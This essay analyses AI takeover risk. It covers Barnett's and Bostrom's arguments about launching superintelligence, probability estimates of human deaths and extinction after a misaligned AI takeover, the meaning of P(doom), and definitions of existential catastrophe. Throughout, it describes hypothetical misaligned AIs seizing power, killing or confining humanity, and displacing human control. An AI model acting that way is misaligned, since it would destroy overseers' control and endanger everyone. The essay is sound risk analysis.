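Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, is optimistic about how people would fare alongside "unaligned" AIs, by which he means AIs that do not share human preferences. In a short 2024 post in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he argued that no single AI is likely to become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights instead, then get jobs and trade with people, who could gain from the exchange. Others who hold this view add that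 AIs would have a selfish reason to respect human property. They argue that newer models will eventually make each AI obsolete, so an AI that helped to rob the weak would set a precedent for newer models to rob it.

This is mainly a reason to doubt that a takeover will happen, and it gives little idea of how people would live after one. One critic imagined many AIs that broadly obey the law but care about humans as little as humans care about flies. They would have more use for the raw materials in cities than for human labour, as in Yudkowsky's objection to trade. The law would protect people only as long as the AIs chose to enforce it. People without political influence are better protected today, because governments and firms need them as workers and taxpayers and so have a reason to pay for their schools and hospitals.

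In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett compares AI to cars. Most people are comfortable with driving, although the lifetime chance of dying in a car is above 1%, and he expects AI to bring far larger benefits than cars do. He relies on models by the economist Chad Jones, in which the tolerable risk depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. If it falls slowly, higher consumption can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction, but if it falls quickly, even infinite consumption justifies very little risk. Longer lives can still justify a large risk in the second case, because the gain and the loss are then both measured in years of life.

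Barnett concludes that delaying AI probably harms people now alive if the chance of extinction, or of something equally bad for them, is below one in three. A takeover that left everyone healthy would not count towards that chance, so expecting to be spared weakens the case for delay. It does not weaken the case for alignment research, which Barnett considers clearly valuable for living people in almost any scenario, because AIs that share human preferences would want to keep humans alive.

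He also answers the objection that cures for ageing are speculative, arguing that an AI powerful enough to wipe humanity out would also be able to extend human life. This addresses doubts about what AI will be able to do, but the argument from living people's interests also depends on the AI using that ability, and a misaligned AI might not.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through the trade-off in much more detail. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because 170,000 people already die each day. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, leaving out future generations, aliens, digital minds and other exotic considerations.

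His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching gives a longer expected life whenever

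(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after success (1/1,400), *p*₀ the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone, and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks that chance. The delay that maximises expected years of life is

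*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting cuts it by five percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die before the launch, so waiting is worthwhile. The balance tips after 9.4 years. Very slow progress in safety can favour an earlier launch, because waiting then achieves little, and very fast progress also shortens the wait because the danger soon passes.

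Bostrom treats an AI catastrophe as the death of everyone until his conclusion. There he says that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the maximum tolerable chance of misalignment is plausibly as high as 100%. In a note, he suggests replacing the probability of extinction with expected fatalities.

That replacement makes the large assumption that survivors of a misaligned launch would get the same 1,400 years as survivors of a successful one. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption. It starts from a 50% chance of misalignment that falls by a tenth each year. The top row is Bostrom's result, and the others come from putting different fates for humanity into his formula.

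| What a misaligned AI does | Best delay before launch |
|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 9.4 years |
| Kills half of humanity, and survivors live 1,400 years on average | 2.8 years |
| Kills a quarter of humanity, and survivors live 1,400 years on average | None |
| Kills half of humanity, and survivors live 40 years on average | 9.2 years |

If a misaligned AI gives survivors the full benefit of its medicine, expecting it to spare many people makes a long delay much harder to justify. But if survivors merely live out a normal lifespan, the best length of delay hardly changes, even though four billion people have escaped death. The argument from living people's interests therefore depends on the assumption that a misaligned AI would share its medicine with survivors. Reasons to expect survival, such as a very slight kindness or a bargain with some other power, may not be reasons to expect the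 AI to share its medicine. The AI might also keep people alive for centuries in conditions they would hate, which would be worse than the last row shows.

Bostrom's results also depend on how much people value distant years. In his basic model, launching immediately is the best choice if the risk is 50% and safety makes no progress. But if people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best choice is never to launch.

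His practical advice is more cautious than readers might expect from the 97% figure. He favours moving quickly until superintelligence is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it fully. He expects safety to improve fastest during that pause, when researchers could study the actual system. But he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, for instance by moving AI work into secret military programmes. He also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving them extra weight would make the best launch date earlier.

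The mathematician Olle Häggström (*Full speed ahead*) reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he has less time to wait for a cure than most people, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. So a person can consider his own survival, much as Bostrom does, and still oppose rushing AI development.

Other critics object to counting only the welfare of people who already exist. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader said this choice decides the answer in advance, because if only living people matter and only AI can make them nearly immortal, humanity should obviously gamble on AI. He suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He was confident they would call it a catastrophe, although no living person would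 die any sooner.

Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on present citizens than on future ones, and may leave future generations worse off by running up debt. In earlier papers, he had taken the opposite view and given full weight to future people, and he thought it useful to work out what each view implies. In another reply, he described concern for existing people as one possible part of a more plausible, complex view.

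That defence is reasonable, but the critic also complained that the paper often drops the condition and states what humanity should do. At least one prominent summary did drop it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, headed his account of the paper with the conclusion that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it".

Barnett also claims that a government which blocks AI development by force harms the people whom AI medicine would have saved. He says that if someone stops a cure from being developed and he then dies of cancer, they have harmed him, whatever they call it. On this view, deaths during a pause carry more weight than deaths that result from a failure to invest in medicine. The claim supports the same conclusion only if the medicine would have reached patients, so it too depends on what AI systems would do for people.

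### Whether AI systems would be worthy successors

After an AI takeover, unlike after an asteroid strike, AIs would be running the world. Barnett expects unaligned AIs to build a civilisation across space. If humans lost control, the value of the future would then depend on what that civilisation was like.

Barnett considers this from the standpoint of total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by their total wellbeing or satisfied preferences and gives human preferences no special standing. Someone could argue that an aligned future would be better even on this view, because unaligned AIs are less likely to be conscious. Barnett replies that consciousness doesn't seem rare. Many people think both octopuses and humans are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Several leading theories also explain consciousness in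 terms of kinds of information processing that AIs could do.

Another argument for alignment is that some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, and aligned AIs would help them. Barnett thinks few people want this. He expects most to spend their resources on their own comfort. He also expects many to protect wild land that a total utilitarian might prefer to cover with data centres full of conscious AIs. Unaligned AIs would also have learned from human writing, so they would probably share many human moral concepts. He concludes that for a total utilitarian, alignment work is plausibly about neutral, and could be good or bad.

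Christiano was more sceptical in a 2018 post on the same question, which Barnett quotes. He thought optimists were picturing AIs as humanity's children, spreading through space and making strange new art. He thought an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising profit was just as realistic. Barnett answers that even an AI with such a goal could be conscious and enjoy achieving it. A person's wish for a luxury watch is arbitrary too, but satisfying it can still make them happy.

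In the discussion of his post, however, Christiano said he would expect little worthwhile experience if an AI filled space with things that happened to be conscious but nobody was trying to give them good lives. A reader of Barnett's post raised the worse possibility that fear and stress could be common in an AI civilisation, because they may help intelligent minds get things done. An AI that didn't care about suffering would have no reason to design it out of its workers.

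Christiano thought that unaligned AI could still have value. He described simulating Earth until evolution produced a civilisation, then giving its members control of the real world. People could first test whether those beings would treat another civilisation decently. They would have their own goals, but they might be good successors. A reader of *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, an essay on Christiano's post, suggested that an AI could consider the interests of all sentient beings without having specifically human values. Such an AI would presumably look after humans too.

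These proposals depend on somebody knowing a good deal about an AI's values before it takes control. They are reasons to study which AIs would make good successors, and perhaps to prepare one as a fallback, but they don't show that whichever AI escapes human control would be a good successor. Forethought, a research organisation, has asked whether people should deliberately hand most high-stakes moral decisions to AI. The concerns it lists include AIs that reflect too little on ethics and decisions that nobody can later undo. People could at least examine those dangers before a planned handover.

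Christiano also said he would strongly prefer aligned AI even if people knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. With aligned AI, humanity could think for longer and still hand over the universe later. One of Barnett's readers made the same point. Barnett replied that waiting looks neutral only to someone who already trusts human values. People now alive will die and other people will replace them, so he thinks the real choice is between successors.

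A similar exchange followed one of Barnett's short posts. Emre Kaplan argued that a 2% better chance of a utopia instead of a mediocre future matters far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner. Barnett replied that the same reasoning would have favored delaying the industrial revolution. Another reader answered that a good outcome in hindsight doesn't show that caution would have been wrong at the time. Barnett's reply has some force if human-controlled societies would use extra time badly. But he also thinks an unaligned future could be better or worse than an aligned one. This uncertainty increases the value of having a chance to find out which.

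The argument about successors depends on the assumption that the AIs which actually take over would create about as much value as a future under human control. It doesn't require humanity to survive, and Barnett accepts that total utilitarians might prefer to create unaligned AIs even if humans went extinct as a result. Survival would at most be evidence of the AI's values. An AI that spared people because it cared about them would probably be a better successor than one that spared them as part of a deal with aliens.

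Barnett himself supports alignment work mainly because it would help people who are already alive, not because of total utilitarianism. This leads back to the question of how those people would live under AI rule.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Some sceptics think the danger has been exaggerated because killing every human is so difficult. People live on every continent and on remote islands, and some spend months in submarines or at polar research stations. A plague or war that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, and one that killed 99.99% would leave about 800,000. If a disaster on that scale is unlikely, the sceptics argue, extinction must be much less likely still, and warnings of extinction mostly describe smaller disasters.

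This is a good reason to keep the chance of extinction separate from the chance of mass death. It applies most strongly to an AI that attacks while humans can still fight back, especially if the AI depends on power stations and factories that people run. After a successful takeover, however, the AI would have no serious opponent and could take decades to find the survivors. It might not even need to look for them, since an industrial expansion that boiled the oceans would kill everyone, including people on islands and in submarines. The AI might still choose to leave people alive, but the difficulty of killing them would no longer protect them.

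Even if some people were certain to survive, the danger could remain enormous. Christiano estimates about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions, which could happen without human extinction. For someone who cares about living people, a disaster that kills 99% of them is almost as bad as one that kills them all.

The survival of a small remnant matters much more under what Barnett calls human species preservationism, the view that humanity's continued existence is important beyond the lives of individual people. He rejects this view, partly because it would justify delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years to reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point. But people who hold it have the best reason to care whether an AI kills 99% of people or everyone. Their relief would still depend on the AI, because 80 million survivors might be able to rebuild after an ordinary plague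 but would need the AI's permission after a takeover.

The argument that misalignment is less urgent because killing everyone is difficult assumes that an AI unable to kill everyone would do much less harm in other ways. One could defend this assumption by arguing that such an AI would also be too weak to take over, or that a failed attempt would kill few people. But neither claim follows from humans having many places to hide.

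## What estimates of death after takeover do to the headline risk

In September 2025, Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die, and humanity would have about a 25% chance of extinction. If a takeover is 20% likely, the chance of extinction from takeover would then be 5%. Someone who thinks, like Soares, that hardly anyone could survive would put that chance close to 20%.

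### How Greenblatt reaches his figures

The estimate comes from the Redwood Research notes, which Greenblatt calls low-effort and very speculative. He gives separate estimates for industrial expansion, an active wish to kill or remake people, and killing during the takeover.

Industrial expansion is the largest part, and the one where he shows most of his steps. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive fails to save them because the AI is impatient, is racing against rivals, or never gets round to it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68%, which he rounds to a 70% chance that people survive the expansion.

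There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a strong motive to spare people, which would probably outweigh impatience or a race, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%. Some AIs may also have no wish to expand quickly, which lowers the risk slightly further. He ends with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Extinction then contributes 15 percentage points to expected deaths from expansion, futures in which most people die but some survive contribute about 7, and futures in which fewer die contribute about 7. He rounds the total to 30%.

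For the other two causes he mostly just states a guess:

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Active wish to kill or remake people | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| Killing during the takeover | No figure | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | No figure | 25% | 50% |

The figures for killing during the takeover apply only to futures in which expansion doesn't cause extinction. They include deaths from failed takeover attempts along the way and killings afterwards that help the AI keep power. The 25% is an average over outcomes that Greenblatt thinks could range from almost nobody dying to most people dying. He expects more deaths if the AI is weaker.

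The three extinction figures add up to about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he thinks about 35% of people die. The final sum is therefore

25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%,

which he reports as about 50%. He doesn't say how he got the 35%, but his other figures lead to nearly the same number. In takeovers that leave survivors, they imply that expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover itself about 21%. Adding a few points for AIs that want people dead, and allowing for the fact that nobody can die twice, gives about 36%.

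His definitions affect these results too. He counts unwanted alteration of a person's mind as death, which raises the figures, but doesn't count uploading that the person would accept, which lowers them. His cutoff for extinction is 300 years after the takeover, though he told a reader that he imagined most of the deaths happening within a few years and that full extinction might take considerably longer. He also sets aside the possibility that our world is already a simulation, which he calls a huge complication. He notes that survivors might suffer something as bad as death or worse, so 50% expected fatalities doesn't mean that the other half of humanity would be all right.

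### How much depends on one input

The 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare humanity matters most in this calculation. Greenblatt expects everyone to die without such a motive, so the remaining 15% counts almost entirely toward the chance of extinction.

A commenter on the Redwood Research notes found the reasoning sensible but couldn't put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people above 10–15%. The commenter gave about 1% to preferences acquired in training, reasoning that training good enough to make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover. The commenter gave another 1% to bargains with humans in parallel quantum worlds where alignment succeeded, and 5–10% to trade with aliens, which would require the aliens to mind humanity's absence in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up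 for.

If this commenter is right and the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning holds, the chance of extinction after a takeover is at least 85%, rather than 25%. Greenblatt thinks trade is slightly more important than kindness, but considers each more likely than not. He and the commenter have the same disagreement about kindness that Christiano and Soares had, and no experiment has yet measured how much a future AI with full power would care about people.

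### What others have guessed

In 2023, a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* gave earlier estimates. The commenter is very probably Greenblatt, since another participant calls them Ryan and the reasoning is much like that of the later notes. The commenter first gave a 50% chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people and, if it does, a two-thirds chance that it kills everyone, which makes extinction after a takeover about 33% likely. A later edit put the chance of killing more than half of people at 40% and lowered the chance of killing more than 99% to 20%, so extinction could be no more than 20% likely.

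If these were Greenblatt's estimates, he lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from about 33% to at most 20%, then raised it to 25%. A change of definition may explain part of the rise. In 2023 the commenter did not count it as killing if an AI let everyone live out a normal lifespan and then let civilisation end. Under the 2025 definition, that could count as extinction if the last person died within 300 years.

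Christiano published a fuller set of guesses in 2023, after some people misinterpreted numbers he had given on a podcast. The main ones were:

- a 22% chance of AI takeover, made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those systems build later
- an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover
- a 9% chance that most humans die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism, during or soon after the arrival of powerful AI
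- a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future.

The last three estimates cover the ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other deaths and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia. None of these numbers is a probability of extinction. By "most" Christiano meant more than half, and he said his probability that most humans would die was fairly close to the share of humans he expected to die.

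Dividing 11% by 22% suggests that about half of takeovers kill most people, which agrees with Greenblatt. The division is approximate, since a takeover might also kill people after the ten years. But the agreement is weak evidence that either estimate is right. One researcher whose figures were similar to Christiano's guessed that the similarity mostly reflected how uninformative such numbers are. Christiano said he might give 33% one day and 66% the next, and that readers should treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures".

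John Clark Levin, who wrote a response to Greenblatt's notes and posted it in 2026, expects far more deaths. His estimates cover all futures with superintelligence, including those without a takeover:

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |

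Levin thinks intermediate death tolls are unlikely. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, so an AI that had been willing to spare them would then have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also keep deaths down until they fail, after which deaths can rise quickly. He compares the result to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He adds that a rogue AI might not be rational enough to work out how little it would lose by sparing people.

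The argument about resistance is a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill billions by accident and then leave the rest alone. It is weaker if the AI is so far ahead that resistance would not threaten it. It also doesn't count against an average death toll of 50%, because a takeover equally likely to kill everyone or nobody would have the same average.

Levin says his figures imply that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That number seems to depend on counting only the first two rows of the table, which add up to 37%, as takeovers. If the middle outcome kills half of humanity on average, expected deaths are 29% plus 4%, and 33 divided by 37 is about 89%. But an AI could also take over while killing hardly anyone. If takeovers like that made up 10 of the 63 percentage points in the bottom row, expected fatalities given takeover would fall to about 70%.

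All these figures are judgements. AI systems have never taken over a country, let alone the world, so there is no data from which to calculate a death rate. Greenblatt points to human coups and Levin to airliner crashes, but either comparison could easily be wrong about AI.

### From takeover risk to the risk of death

Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris said in 2026 that he put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would happen after one. Combining their figures gives:

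- probability of extinction: 35% × 25% = 8.75%, or about 9%
- expected fatalities: 35% × 50% = 17.5% of people now alive, or about 1.4 billion.

The 9% is the chance that AI takes over within ten years and humanity then dies out within 300 years of the takeover. Shlegeris was answering someone who had asked about extinction in the next ten years. On these figures, the chance that a takeover causes extinction that soon must be lower than 9%, since the last people might survive for a long time afterward.

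Keeping takeover at 35% and changing only what happens afterwards shows how far the result can move:

| Whose view of what follows a takeover | Probability of extinction | Expected fatalities |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 9% | 17.5% |
| Christiano, 2023 | No figure | About 17.5% |
| Levin, 2026 | At most 27% | 31% |
| The commenter who doubts that AI would care even slightly | 30% or more | 30% or more |

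Levin's figure for extinction is an upper limit because his 29% includes futures in which a tiny remnant survives.

Combining one person's probability of takeover with another's estimate of deaths after takeover can mislead, because the two may define takeover differently. Greenblatt's definition excludes power that people trade away, and Christiano's does not. The death rate may also depend on when takeover happens. By Greenblatt's reasoning, someone who expects a fairly weak AI to seize power soon should expect more killing than someone who expects a vastly superior AI to do it later.

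The products also leave out every AI-related death in futures where no takeover succeeds. A rogue AI might kill millions in an attempt that fails, or people might use AI to fight a deadlier war. In Christiano's estimates, causes other than takeover account for almost half of the chance that most humans die.

### Three numbers that people call P(doom)

Based on Shlegeris's estimate of takeover and Greenblatt's estimates of what follows, P(doom) could be 35%, 17.5% or 9%, depending on what "doom" means. The 35% is the chance that AI systems take control of the world from people. The 17.5% is the average living person's chance of being killed as a result, so it matters most to someone wondering about her own survival or her children's. The 9% is the chance that no humans are left.

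A listener who takes the 35% for her own chance of dying will think that chance is twice as high as these estimates imply. If she hears only the 9%, she will think it is about half as high as they imply, and she may also conclude that humans have a 91% chance of staying in charge. But someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, and considers permanent disempowerment almost as bad as extinction, has good reason to look first at the 35%. No single number is right for everyone, so speakers have to say which one they mean.

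People often don't say whether "doom" includes disempowerment, or disagree about whether it should. In *quick polls on agi doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The campaign group PauseAI keeps a list of well-known people's P(doom) figures and warns that the figures are based on different definitions and often lack a time horizon. In one version of the list, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's figure referred specifically to AI takeover, while AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's referred to extinction within 30 years if AI remained unregulated.

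A journalist can lose the distinction between mass death and extinction even when the speaker makes it. Christiano told a podcast that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead, which allows for billions of survivors. Al-Sibai's article, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, quoted him accurately but introduced the remark as a warning about the end of humanity, and its headline gave only the top of his range.

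Giving separate numbers for doom and extinction avoids much of this confusion. A commenter who had heard Buterin on another podcast reported that he put his P(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Extinction by 2050 would then make up at least three quarters of his P(doom), a share the commenter thought far too high. The commenter's own P(doom) was 60%, but they put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 10%, almost the same as Buterin's estimate.

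## Whether survival without power is an existential catastrophe

Researchers who publish a figure for AI risk often mean the chance of an existential catastrophe, a wider category than extinction. Whether that category includes a comfortable life under AI rule depends partly on the researcher's definition and partly on what they think would have made the future good.

### Definitions based on potential and on value

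Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. People can recover from or cope with an "endurable" disaster, while a "terminal" one kills them or cripples their lives for good. His examples include a life sentence in prison as well as death for a single person, and permanent enslavement as well as genocide for a whole people. An existential risk is terminal for all of humanity. It would either annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so the concept has covered some futures with survivors from the start.

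Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes:

- Bangs, in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct fairly suddenly, by accident or through a deliberate act.
- Crunches, in which human life continues but humanity can never become posthuman, meaning that it never grows far beyond present human abilities.
- Shrieks, in which a posthuman world does arise but achieves only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
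- Whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things we value.

Badly programmed superintelligence appears in two of these classes. Bostrom's bangs include an AI that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked for the answer. His shrieks include an AI that takes over and carries out faulty goals without necessarily killing anyone. He also wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. That figure covers all four classes, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction.

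In a 2013 paper he replaced the classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, and specified that the potential at stake is for "desirable future development". In flawed realisation, civilisation develops technology about as far as it can go but obtains very little of the value this makes possible. A takeover that leaves survivors comfortable but powerless fits this class best.

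In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) question Bostrom's requirement that the loss in an existential catastrophe be permanent. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, so by Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe occurred, even though people would have had every reason to prevent the regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. The regime's takeover then counts as one catastrophe, and a later event that ends the hope of escape counts as a second. An escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", a sudden large gain in expected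 value. By this definition, an AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if the AI systems later gave humanity its power back.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, returned to defining existential catastrophe by lost potential. He groups the ways of losing it by the outcome humanity is locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation is intact but has "little or no value". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes two passages from Ord that bear on a comfortable life under AI rule. In one, he says that a catastrophe is existential only if very little of our potential remains, though he leaves the threshold vague. In the other, he says that if our potential greatly exceeds what we have now, locking in the present state of the world would be enough to count. He compares this to parents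 who choose not to educate their child, who does not suffer at the time but may lose most of what her life could have been.

In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths human civilisation could realistically take. He gives a 95% chance to his last premise, that the unintended disempowerment of nearly all of humanity would be such an event. He expects AI systems with unintended goals to choose much worse paths than people could have taken.

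### One formula for all of them

The philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks the definitions based on potential and on expected value are equivalent once "potential" has a workable meaning. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) considers defining it as the best future that is still possible. But hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. An AI that rules the universe could always change its mind and hand it over to humanity, so under that definition a takeover would leave humanity's potential untouched.

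She also considers a definition based on the value we could expect if humanity always acted as well as it could. She rejects it because it leaves out disasters that consist of people acting badly, such as a permanent dictatorship. This objection matters less for AI takeover, where the rulers aren't human and even perfect conduct by the survivors would change little. But a definition also has to cover human dictatorships, and she settles on one based on expected value.

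In simplified form, the test she arrives at is that an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(*C*) > α × [E − E(*X*)],

where E is the expected value of the future beforehand, E(*C*) is its expected value if *C* happens, and E(*X*) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. The number α sets how large a fraction has to be lost. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable.

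Suppose a future under human control is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and survival under AI rule is worth 2. If people thought human control and AI rule equally likely before the takeover, E was 51. The takeover lowers E to 2, a loss of 96%, which passes both thresholds. If survival under AI rule is worth 40, E falls from 70 to 40. This loss of 43% passes neither threshold, so the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe.

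Using expected value has an odd consequence for pessimists. Someone who already thought AI rule 99% likely, and worth 2, would have put E at about 3. For that person, the takeover reduces E by a third, which falls short of both thresholds, so most of the catastrophe must have happened earlier. Greaves accepts that the verdict can vary with the evaluator and the date. She gives "unaligned AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe" as an example of a claim that might be true on some reasonable sets of beliefs and false on others.

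### Four futures with survivors

In each case below, people are alive and well but AI systems hold all the power. The table assumes that in the first, second and fourth cases the AIs do nothing valuable with whatever they keep for themselves. Several answers are conditional because the definitions leave "potential" and "value" open to interpretation.

| What happens to humanity | Bostrom, 2002 and 2013 | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Ord, 2020 | Carlsmith, 2021 |
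|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives on a protected Earth for ever | Yes | Yes, if most expected value lay beyond Earth | Yes, if our potential greatly exceeds life today | Yes, if the lost paths were much better |
| Gets one galaxy out of four billion | Unclear what counts as "drastic" | Depends on how value grows with resources | Unclear whether "very little" remains | Depends on how value grows with resources |
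| Watches an AI civilisation carry out considered human values | No | No | Probably not | No, so his last premise would fail |
| Has plenty of space but may never change or grow | Yes in 2002, as a crunch; in 2013 it depends on what is desirable | Depends on how much value lies in growth | Depends on what our potential was for | Depends on how much value lies in growth |

A definition based purely on human extinction gives "no" in every row.

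There is most agreement that the protected Earth would be an existential catastrophe, although this depends on valuing what lies beyond Earth. The case where humanity keeps one galaxy is harder, because one galaxy in four billion is a minute share but also an enormous place. If value is proportional to resources, humanity has lost more than 99.9999999% of it. But suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of value, as it might for someone who cares mostly about variety and discovery. If value grows, for example, with the logarithm of one plus the number of stars, and each galaxy has 100 billion stars, then keeping one galaxy preserves 53% of the value of having them all, and keeping only the sun preserves about 1.5%. On this scale, keeping one galaxy is not an existential catastrophe even if the threshold is a 50% loss of value, while keeping only the protected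 Earth is one even if the threshold is a 90% loss.

The case of the AI civilisation raises the question of whether "humanity" means only human beings. Bostrom wrote of intelligent life that originated on Earth, which includes any AI built here. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that his focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude the value of the environment or other animals. Greaves is more explicit: she thinks it need not be a catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if another kind of being, including AI, replaced humans as the dominant species, provided the newcomers were also intelligent and sentient. Even replacement by AI that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create great numbers of other beings with good lives. So the third case can be a loss for the people in it without being an existential catastrophe under any of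 these definitions.

Under Bostrom's 2002 classification, the last case is a crunch, because human life can never become posthuman. Adding up expected value gives a less certain answer. Bostrom's later estimate of how many lives the cosmic endowment could support counted human-like minds. If humanity filled space with people much like us, someone who values the future by the number of happy people in it could consider almost nothing lost, but someone who thinks the best lives are far beyond what present-day human minds can experience would consider most of the future's value lost.

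### The case for including it

The strongest reason to count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe is that the loss could be about as large as the loss from extinction, and equally final. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, a totalitarian regime with no possibility of escape lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano causes decades of crop failure and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the harm is done when the regime takes hold, because from then on something is bound to wipe out humanity eventually. An AI that confined people to Earth might protect them from volcanoes, but it would still have taken away nearly all the space and time they could have used. If they died out a million years later, it would be a mistake to count only their deaths as the catastrophe, because most of the loss would have occurred when the AI confined them.

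Survivors would also depend entirely on the AI's continued willingness to keep them alive. An event that leaves everyone alive today but permanently lets AI systems decide whether people go on living changes the expected value of the future before the AI makes that decision. This reason applies even to readers who don't value distant galaxies. It is weaker if the AI has a stable reason for sparing people, such as a bargain it has bound itself to.

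Both outcomes also call for the same kind of prevention. Ord argues that humanity cannot handle existential risks by trial and error, since it gets no second attempt. That is true of a permanent takeover whether or not it kills anyone. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) reports that people who want to improve the long-term future commonly try to avoid futures of "roughly zero value", giving human extinction and misaligned takeover as examples. A single term for both is convenient when the aim is to avoid such futures.

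### The case for keeping it separate

The category is convenient, but it groups the death of every human with lives that many people would accept. It also leaves out some of the worst things that could happen. A plague that killed seven billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the remaining billion rebuilt everything, while a protected Earth on which nobody suffered could be one. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that for humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters so far, including world wars, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He added that calling a disaster endurable doesn't make it acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that genocide should rank higher, because those who commit it try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth permanently. The chapter argues that this fits Bostrom's own description of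 a lasting constraint on humanity's potential.

This objection shows that "existential" ranks outcomes by one kind of loss, and that people can't tell from the word how many would die. It doesn't show that the loss after a peaceful takeover is small.

People also disagree about what humanity's potential is for. Bostrom noted that if a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to a splendid posthuman world 80 years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead. He left open whether it must. Someone with a person-affecting view might say that it must, and add that a takeover which gave everyone alive a long and happy life would not be a catastrophe of any kind.

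*Democratising Risk* argues more generally that definitions in this field can hide moral assumptions, and recommends studying extinction separately from the ethics of extinction. *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes splitting existential risk into extinction, collapse, flawed realisation and plateauing (progress that levels off far too low), on the grounds that many more moral theories support worrying about the first two than the last two. A comfortable life without power falls within the last two categories.

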